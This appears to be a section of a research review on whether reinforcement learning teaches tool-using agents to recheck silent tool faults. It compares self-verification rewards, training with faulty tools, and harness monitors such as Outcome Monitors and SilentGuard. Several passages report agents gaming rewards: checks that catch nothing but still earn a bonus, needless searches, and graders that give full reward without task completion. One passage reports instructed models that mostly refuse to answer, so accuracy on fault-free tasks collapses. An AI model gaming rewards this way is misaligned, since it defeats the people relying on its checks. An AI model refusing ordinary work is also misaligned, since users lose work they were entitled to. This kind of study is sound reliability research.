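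Part of the improvement in judging answers may also come from the model answering more problems correctly. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, a model that approves all its own answers gets a score equal to its accuracy. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the starting model answered 56.0 percent correctly and scored 72.9 as a judge. After training on mathematics, it answered 77.7 percent correctly and scored 81.2. Its lead over a judge that approves everything shrank from about 17 points to less than 4.

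Under the same interpretation of the score, the mixed model's collapse looks odd. The model followed 93.5 percent of instructions correctly on one benchmark but scored only 27.5 when judging that work from the full reasoning, so it must have rejected most of its own correct answers. The paper gives the opposite explanation, that a judge who reads a sound plan overlooks a faulty result. That fits the numbers poorly unless the score measures something else.

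The tool-use result is more encouraging. The researchers suggest that an agent trained over many turns has to evaluate what each tool call returns, and so learns to follow a chain of steps critically. About half of the gain came from the instruction-following benchmark, where the score rose from 72.3 to 88.5. But these models were judging finished work on request, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tool-use model would have made a second call unprompted during a task.

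### Doubting a tool

A model can be good at finding its own mistakes and still trust a tool's wrong answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested 14 models on questions, first without tools and then with a tool that returned a plausible wrong answer. On questions the models could answer correctly alone, they adopted the wrong answer 56.4 percent of the time when it came from a web search, 33.5 percent when it came from a program that ran calculations, and 26.8 percent when it came from another language model that summarised documents.

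The arithmetic results show that missing ability isn't the whole explanation. Four GPT models got 85 to 94 percent of the calculations right unaided. When the calculating program returned a wrong number, they gave up a correct answer for it in about half the cases or more. They adopted far fewer wrong numbers when the same output came from the user or as background text, so they seem to place special trust in tool results.

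Reasoning helped somewhat here. In two sizes of Qwen model, the version that reasons before answering adopted fewer plausible wrong results from all three tools. Such a model can recheck a calculation using the numbers it already has, but with a stock figure it can at best notice that something looks odd unless it goes back to the database. Outcome rewards could teach a model to recheck its calculations without teaching it to query the database again, and the evidence about DeepSeek-R1 concerns only the first habit.

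### Training with wrong tool results

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues came closest to a test with harmful faults. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to serve simulated retail customers. For each task, eight of the 16 runs had no faults. In the other eight, 26 percent of tool calls produced an explicit error and 14 percent a silent one, up to five faults per run. A silent fault emptied an important field, returned an outdated status or shifted a number by 10 to 25 percent. In some runs, a tool was also blocked throughout. The reward depended on completing the task. Failed runs earned partial credit for correct actions, and checks earned no bonus.

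On 402 tasks the model had not trained on, its success rate under faults rose from 20.1 to 26.4 percent. The gains in other domains were small, with 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three tasks out of 200) on a general function-calling benchmark.

The researchers also compared results for each fault before and after training, this time with the recovery prompt in place at both points. Training added 10.5 points in runs with a shifted number, 5.4 with an outdated status and 4.5 with an emptied field. For explicit errors, it added between 1.0 and 12.5 points. So outcome rewards seem to have helped with silent faults about as much as with explicit ones.

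These results don't yet show that the agent learned to doubt its tools. The prompt used in training told it to confirm every required field from tool responses before taking an irreversible action. Since one run could contain several faults, better handling of a timeout might explain success in a run that also had a shifted number. The researchers trained each model only once and didn't count how often the agent read a value a second time. The prompt alone raised the number of steps under faults from 10.3 to 12.8, and adding training raised it only to 13.4.

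The experiment provides some evidence that training did not lead to excessive checking. After training with faults in 40 percent of calls, the model with the prompt completed 63.9 percent of fault-free tasks, compared with 64.3 percent for the untrained model, and its runs took 12.3 steps instead of 11.9. When 5 percent of calls were faulty, it completed 62.2 percent of tasks, compared with 53.2 percent for the untrained model. The deduction for long runs may have kept checking in proportion, so an agent trained without one could behave differently.

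Chen, Cai and colleagues trained a model with several kinds of noise, including misleading tool results, failed calls, truncated output and confusing users. They scored clean and noisy runs separately, so that a run was not marked down for a fault that others in its group did not face. On noisy food-delivery tasks, their 8-billion-parameter model completed 21.5 percent after this training, compared with 16.0 percent after training without noise and 11.75 percent before any training. They found similar advantages in retail, airline and other settings.

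After training with noise, the agent made fewer tool calls, although we would expect more from an agent that had learned to reread its sources. On noisy retail tasks, calls fell from 13.9 to 11.4 per run, compared with 13.7 after training without noise. The agent may have dropped useless repeats and added a few useful second readings, but we can't tell from the total. A language model also assigned the training rewards from a written rubric, so some misleading results may have gone unscored. The results combine misleading output with the other disturbances.

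No published training run seems to have injected only silent faults, rewarded only the outcome, given no instruction to check, and counted how often the agent checked. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes erroneous tool outputs, but a judge scores whether the model responds to them as expected, so the reward covers the response as well as the outcome.

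### When the grader misses the harm

Task designers can easily create the unscored case by accident. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that some graders in a large collection of training tasks lacked a necessary test, so an agent could earn full reward without completing the task. Other graders rejected correct solutions. A model trained on a random sample of these tasks did clearly worse on average than the paper's main model, though the missing tests were only one of several defects.

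Graders that err at random do much less damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted rewards during a coding model's training. Performance stayed within 1 point of clean training at error rates up to 20 percent and was about 2 points lower at 30 percent. Those errors were spread over whole groups of runs at random, and the paper does not claim that training would withstand a persistent bias.

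A grader that never checks the stock level the agent reports has a persistent bias. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such systematic errors. In one experiment, the grader accepted answers that were close to the right number. By about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and training stalled because almost every run earned the reward. An agent that reports 140 units to such a grader would have no reason to check again, and training would discourage checking if it carried any penalty. These experiments measured answer quality, so the effect on checking is a prediction.

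### Training with clean tools

If tools never fail in training, an agent should stop making extra calls when the reward penalizes them, but outcome-only rewards often don't. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that during outcome-only training, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 turns with tool calls, more than it needed to reach correct answers. This count doesn't distinguish calls that recheck an earlier result from unnecessary calls for new information. An agent that makes more calls because they carry no penalty hasn't learned what to do when two results disagree.

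Outcome rewards can nevertheless change how tools affect a model. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that could crop and enlarge part of an image. Training reduced the harm from tool use more reliably than it improved results on questions the models got wrong without the tool. The models learned a kind of caution, but only against being misled by their own use of the tool. They had no false output to guard against, because an enlarged image is an accurate copy of part of the original.

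Tool use may also make agents more trusting. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) compared tool-using agents with instruction-following models and found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, led to severe overconfidence, while verification tools kept confidence better grounded. An overconfident agent in effect assumes too low a value of *p*, so it makes too few checks. The comparison does not show how much of the overconfidence came from training.

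### Do habits learned on one fault carry over to another?

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions. To test transfer, they then evaluated it on runtime errors such as timeouts and rate limits, a class of faults left out of training. Training on the first set of faults recovered about 27 percent of the accuracy that the same model lost to runtime errors when trained on clean data. The researchers suggest that the model had become more persistent in retrying.

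This result provides little evidence about silent faults, because every unseen fault in the test came with an error message. A model only had to try again when told that something had gone wrong. With a silent fault, persistence might even lead an agent to carry on with the wrong figure. The reward also scored the name and arguments of each tool call, so it was more detailed than a reward for the final outcome alone.

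## What do rewards for checking, instructions and outside checks achieve?

If rewarding the outcome teaches an agent too little about checking, developers can reward the checking itself, train on examples of it, or ask for it in the prompt. They can also leave the agent unchanged and have the harness inspect what the tools return.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on verification alone. The model first attempts a batch of mathematics problems, and a program marks each answer right or wrong against a reference. The model then sees a problem with one of its own answers and judges whether the answer is correct. It receives a reward if its verdict matches the program's mark, but none for solving the problem.

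To keep a model that approves everything from scoring well, the researchers show it equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The table compares this training with ordinary training on solving problems and with a schedule that alternates between the two. The last three columns show how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model size (parameters) | Problems solved: trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Correct verdicts: before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
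|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only on verdicts solved about as many problems as models trained the usual way, and their solutions were shorter. The largest model used about a quarter as many tokens. But its verdicts were only 0.7 points better than those of the model trained to solve problems, and the researchers did not test larger models.

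Another of their experiments comes closer to a latent error. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems and asked each model to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the other two. However, it could find these mistakes by redoing the working, which would not reveal that a stock level of 140 should be 410.

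### Rewarding an agent for judging what its tools return

Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to tool results. Their method, SVRL, trains a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about images with the help of web searches. After each search, the model has to mark every result 1 (useful) or 0 (not useful) before it goes on. The reward for a run is

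*R* = 0.9 · *r*<sub>acc</sub> · *r*<sub>aware</sub> · *r*<sub>count</sub> · *r*<sub>query</sub> · *r*<sub>result</sub> + 0.1 · *r*<sub>format</sub>.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| *r*<sub>acc</sub> | 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| *r*<sub>aware</sub> | 0.1 if the agent searched although the untrained model could answer without tools, otherwise 1 |
| *r*<sub>count</sub> | The share of the five requested search queries that are valid and distinct; 1 if the agent ran no text search |
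| *r*<sub>query</sub> | Agreement with GPT-5 on which queries are useful |
| *r*<sub>result</sub> | Agreement with GPT-5 on which search results support the answer |
| *r*<sub>format</sub> | 0 to 1, for following the required format |

Because the first five terms multiply, a wrong answer earns at most 0.1, however well the agent judged its sources. A right answer with an agreement of 0.7 on the search results and full scores on the other terms earns 0.73. GPT-5 labels the queries and results with access to the correct answer, which the trained agent does not have.

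On FVQA, a set of factual questions about images, the agent's accuracy was 65.3 percent, against 56.4 percent for a model trained on the answer, the format and a general penalty for searching. The agent also searched on fewer questions, 61.4 percent instead of 80.3. On InfoSeek, a related set, accuracy rose from 55.1 to 64.7 percent. The researchers also changed the training algorithm, so the reward terms may not account for the whole gain. When they added the terms in stages, the version that included the verdicts on search results scored 64.2 percent, against 59.9 for one with the search penalty but no verdicts.

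Both methods train a model to judge material it already has, which helps when that material contains a sign of an error, but neither rewards a second reading. If developers applied SVRL's reward to the stock order, GPT-5 would mark the figure of 140 as wrong because it has the correct one. The agent doesn't have it, so it would earn the most reward by approving every ordinary-looking figure, since most are correct.

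### Empty checks

A reward for checking can also produce checks that catch nothing. Suppose a developer pays a bonus *b* every time the agent looks at a source again. The earlier break-even condition for a check, *p* · *d* · Δ > *c*, then becomes

*p* · *d* · Δ + *b* > *c*.

If the bonus for checking is larger than the reward the agent loses by checking, then checking raises its total reward even when the tools never fail (*p* = 0) or the check could not detect a fault (*d* = 0). Training then favours the action that loses the least reward while still counting as a check. Rereading its own notes, where the figure is still 140, would earn the agent the same bonus as querying the database.

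Sathish and colleagues observed something similar. In a version with the reward for useful queries but without *r*<sub>aware</sub>, the model learned to search on 97.6 percent of questions, and accuracy rose only from 56.4 to 57.7 percent. Limiting the reward to right answers did not prevent this, because the model could search needlessly and still answer correctly. The model was searching for new information rather than rechecking what it already had, but the incentive is the same.

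The agent's written verdicts were somewhat informative but lenient. Among 5,490 search results that both the agent and GPT-5 judged, the agent accepted 97 percent of those GPT-5 called useful and 58 percent of those GPT-5 called noise. The two agreed on 71.3 percent, compared with the 53.4 percent they would have agreed on if the agent had accepted everything.

Empty checks also occur without a bonus. Chen, Wang and colleagues cite analyses that found most of the apparent self-checking in reasoning models is "fake verification" that has little effect on the final answer. They attribute their own models' shorter solutions to fewer such checks, but shorter solutions are only indirect evidence of this.

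One remedy is to give the bonus only when a second reading exposes a wrong figure. Checking is then worthwhile only if *p* · *d* · (Δ + *b*) > *c*, so an agent with reliable tools again has no reason to check. But the bonus becomes as rare as the faults, and an agent that never checks never receives it. No published experiment seems to have rewarded an agent for rereading a source and then counted how many rereads could have caught a fault.

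### Training on examples of recovery

Examples avoid that problem because they show the model actions it would not have tried. PALADIN, a 2025 system by Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues, trains an agent on runs that recover from tool failures and retrieves similar examples while the agent works. *Outcome Monitors* contrasts PALADIN with its own focus on inconsistencies that produce no error message. This suggests that most of the faults PALADIN handled did produce one, but does not prove it.

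The difference matters because an example that opens with an error message teaches the agent how to respond to one. An example that teaches the agent to check for silent faults would have to include a second reading made before anything looked wrong. The training set would also need many examples in which the second reading confirms the first, or the agent might learn that the first is usually wrong.

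A model trained on examples of recovery may also learn to handle only the faults in those examples. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested Phi-4-mini, a small model that received a warning whenever a consistency check failed. Before training, it gave a wrong count in 73.3 percent of runs with five kinds of fault that the training did not include. Training on examples of declining to answer cut this to 6.7 percent, and training on examples of repairing the count cut it to 45.3 percent. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the five faults with some randomness in the model's output, the model trained to repair gave a wrong count in 90.0 percent of runs, compared with 72.8 percent for the untrained model.

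### Why a cue may work where an instruction does not

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but they have had mixed results. Kraishan's general reminder to check had no measurable effect, but ToolMaze's warning clearly helped agents recover from results that contained visible signs of error. In SSCBench, agents reread the reservation much less often when He and colleagues removed a cue to do so.

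Instructions can also make an agent too cautious. In the main test in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, agents counted catalogue records that matched several conditions, and the catalogue service silently returned wrong counts. Seven open models gave wrong answers 73.3 percent of the time with a general warning about unreliable tools and 74.0 percent without it. The researchers then described an exact consistency check and told the agents to run it themselves. The share of wrong answers from three GPT-5.6 models fell from 70.2 to 4.5 percent, but their accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent. The researchers suggest that the models mostly refused to answer.

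Kraishan suggested that an instruction given at the start of a run may lose its effect once the agent is busy with its plan. An instruction to investigate odd results also doesn't help with a silent fault, because the result doesn't look odd. A cue placed beside the result appears when the agent can check it and can name the action to take, so the agent doesn't need to suspect a fault first.

### Notes attached to suspicious results

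*Outcome Monitors* tests cues of this kind. The software first records regularities in each tool's results from clean runs of other tasks, which the researchers call contracts. For example, a price is always positive, or a flight number matches the one in the request. When a new result breaks a contract, the monitor attaches a note before the agent chooses its next action. The note names the broken contract and lists the tools that could do the same job. The agent still sees the result and can ignore the note.

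The main experiment used 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, each with a transient or permanent silent fault. Four models attempted every task once with the monitor and once without. They completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9 percent) without the monitor; with it, they completed 90 (28.1 percent) and failed 230. In 62 pairs only the monitored run succeeded, and in 7 only the unmonitored one did. Both versions of the prompt already contained ToolMaze's warning, so the monitor's note helped beyond any effect of that warning.

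Further tests showed that the note helped by listing alternative tools. On 57 other tasks, two models completed 29 of 114 runs without warnings, 30 when every tool result carried a general warning, and 43 when the warning also listed alternative tools. The note's timing seemed to matter less. Delaying it until the next normal result changed the number of completed runs from 33 to 32, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points. A cue may therefore work mainly by pointing to something the agent can do.

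The catalogue test supports this. After a failed consistency check, 70.1 percent of answers were wrong when agents received only a warning, compared with 37.2 percent when the warning also named other tools. Most of that drop came from agents giving no count, because the fault persisted on every call.

The monitor adds about 7 percent to the cost of running the models, and it raises some false alarms. Across 114 pairs of runs without faults, the monitored and unmonitored agents each completed 74 tasks. In five pairs only the monitored agent completed the task, and in five others only the unmonitored agent did, so the average effect was zero even though some individual runs got worse.

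The monitor is limited mainly by what a contract can express. On faults copied from production incidents, it caught 25 of 30 that broke a rule about a value, but only 6 of 27 that altered text within a plausible message. In the catalogue test, the same kind of contract flagged 3.5 percent of runs with a fault and 6.2 percent of runs without one. An incorrect stock level of 140 would also pass, because it is a positive whole number in the right field.

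### Withholding a result that fails an exact test

The harness needs more evidence than the number itself to catch a plausible wrong number. SilentGuard, the system in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, gets this evidence by sending the tool related queries. Suppose a catalogue holds 200 tumour samples, 120 of which passed quality control. SilentGuard can request the total, the number that passed and the number that did not, and the last two should add up to the total. If the service ignores the quality filter, it returns 200 for all three queries, so the last two add up to 400 instead of 200. SilentGuard also rejects a request that uses a parameter missing from the service's published list.

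SilentGuard runs these checks on each result as it arrives. If a check fails, it repeats the call once. If the new result also fails an exact check, it removes the figure before the agent sees the result. At the end, it accepts only a count that passed. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined. If only learned contracts are available, it issues a warning and leaves the result in place.

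The table gives the average results of seven open models on the catalogue tasks, as percentages of runs.

| Protection | Wrong count | Correct count | No count | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Warning after a failed check | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warning, and permission to give no count | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| SilentGuard | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

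SilentGuard does better than withholding answers at random, unlike Gurram's monitor, because accuracy without a fault stayed at 84.9 percent. It mainly replaced wrong answers with no answer, which is reasonable here because the service could rarely supply the right one. On nine real public services, the agents' documentation contained one wrong filter name. When SilentGuard rejected the bad request, the agent could correct it, and correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent.

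The extra queries roughly doubled the time per run with a fault, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds. They also fail if the tool is consistently wrong. When the researchers built a service whose false answers agreed with one another, the full check caught 2.8 percent of them.

### Is reading again enough?

On ToolMaze, SilentGuard relied only on learned contracts, so it could repeat a suspicious call and attach a warning but could not withhold a result. The researchers compared it with blind retry, which sends every call twice and keeps the second result. Seven open models attempted 180 tasks, and the researchers varied how many calls to a tool the silent fault affected. The figures are success rates in percent, and all three versions included contract warnings.

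| Harness | First call faulty | First two calls faulty | Every call faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic repeat | 39.9 | 32.5 | 25.6 |
| SilentGuard: repeats flagged calls | 47.6 | 46.4 | 24.4 |
| Blind retry: repeats every call | 60.4 | 56.0 | 27.0 |

Blind retry, which automatically repeats a call whether or not anything looks wrong, clears a fault that affects only the first call. If the fault affects two calls, the repeat also returns a corrupted result, so the researchers had predicted almost no benefit. Blind retry still scored 23.5 points more than no repeat, likely because the repeat used up the second faulty call and the agent got a true result the next time it called the tool. As expected, repeating did almost nothing against a fault on every call.

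Blind retry is unsafe for tools that do more than read data. It repeated 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A developer could restrict blind retry to read-only tools, but it would still double the number of calls to them.

### When the contradiction comes many steps later

At step 3 of the stock order, nothing in the log contradicts the reading of 140, but the agent may happen to read the stock again at step 12 and get 410. Outcome Monitors would pass both figures, because its contracts describe what a normal result looks like and both fit. SilentGuard would probably pass them too. Its exact tests compare queries made at about the same time, and only 5 of the 16 single-item lookup operations its researchers examined allow such a test. Neither system compares a new reading with an older one of the same quantity, so both could miss a contradiction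 already in the log.

A model trained to judge might notice that the two figures conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiment with planted mistakes gives some reason to expect this, but only for mathematics without tools. SVRL's verdicts cover only the latest search results, and its runs last at most three steps, so its reward gives the agent no practice in going back to an early result.

Blind retry could correct the figure at step 3 if the database had recovered by the second call. But ToolMaze's faults end after a set number of calls, whereas a slow database recovers with time. Retrying one second later may return the same old copy, while reading the figure again at step 21 probably would not.

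A check just before the agent uses a value is therefore better suited to a long delay. It gives a temporary fault the most time to clear, takes one call per order instead of one per result, and works even if neither the agent nor the harness suspected a fault. The closest tested example is SSCBench's cue to reread the reservation. A harness could also refuse to place an order until it had read the stock again, but none of these studies tested that rule. It would still fail if the tool kept returning 140, and a delivery between the two readings could make the result misleading.
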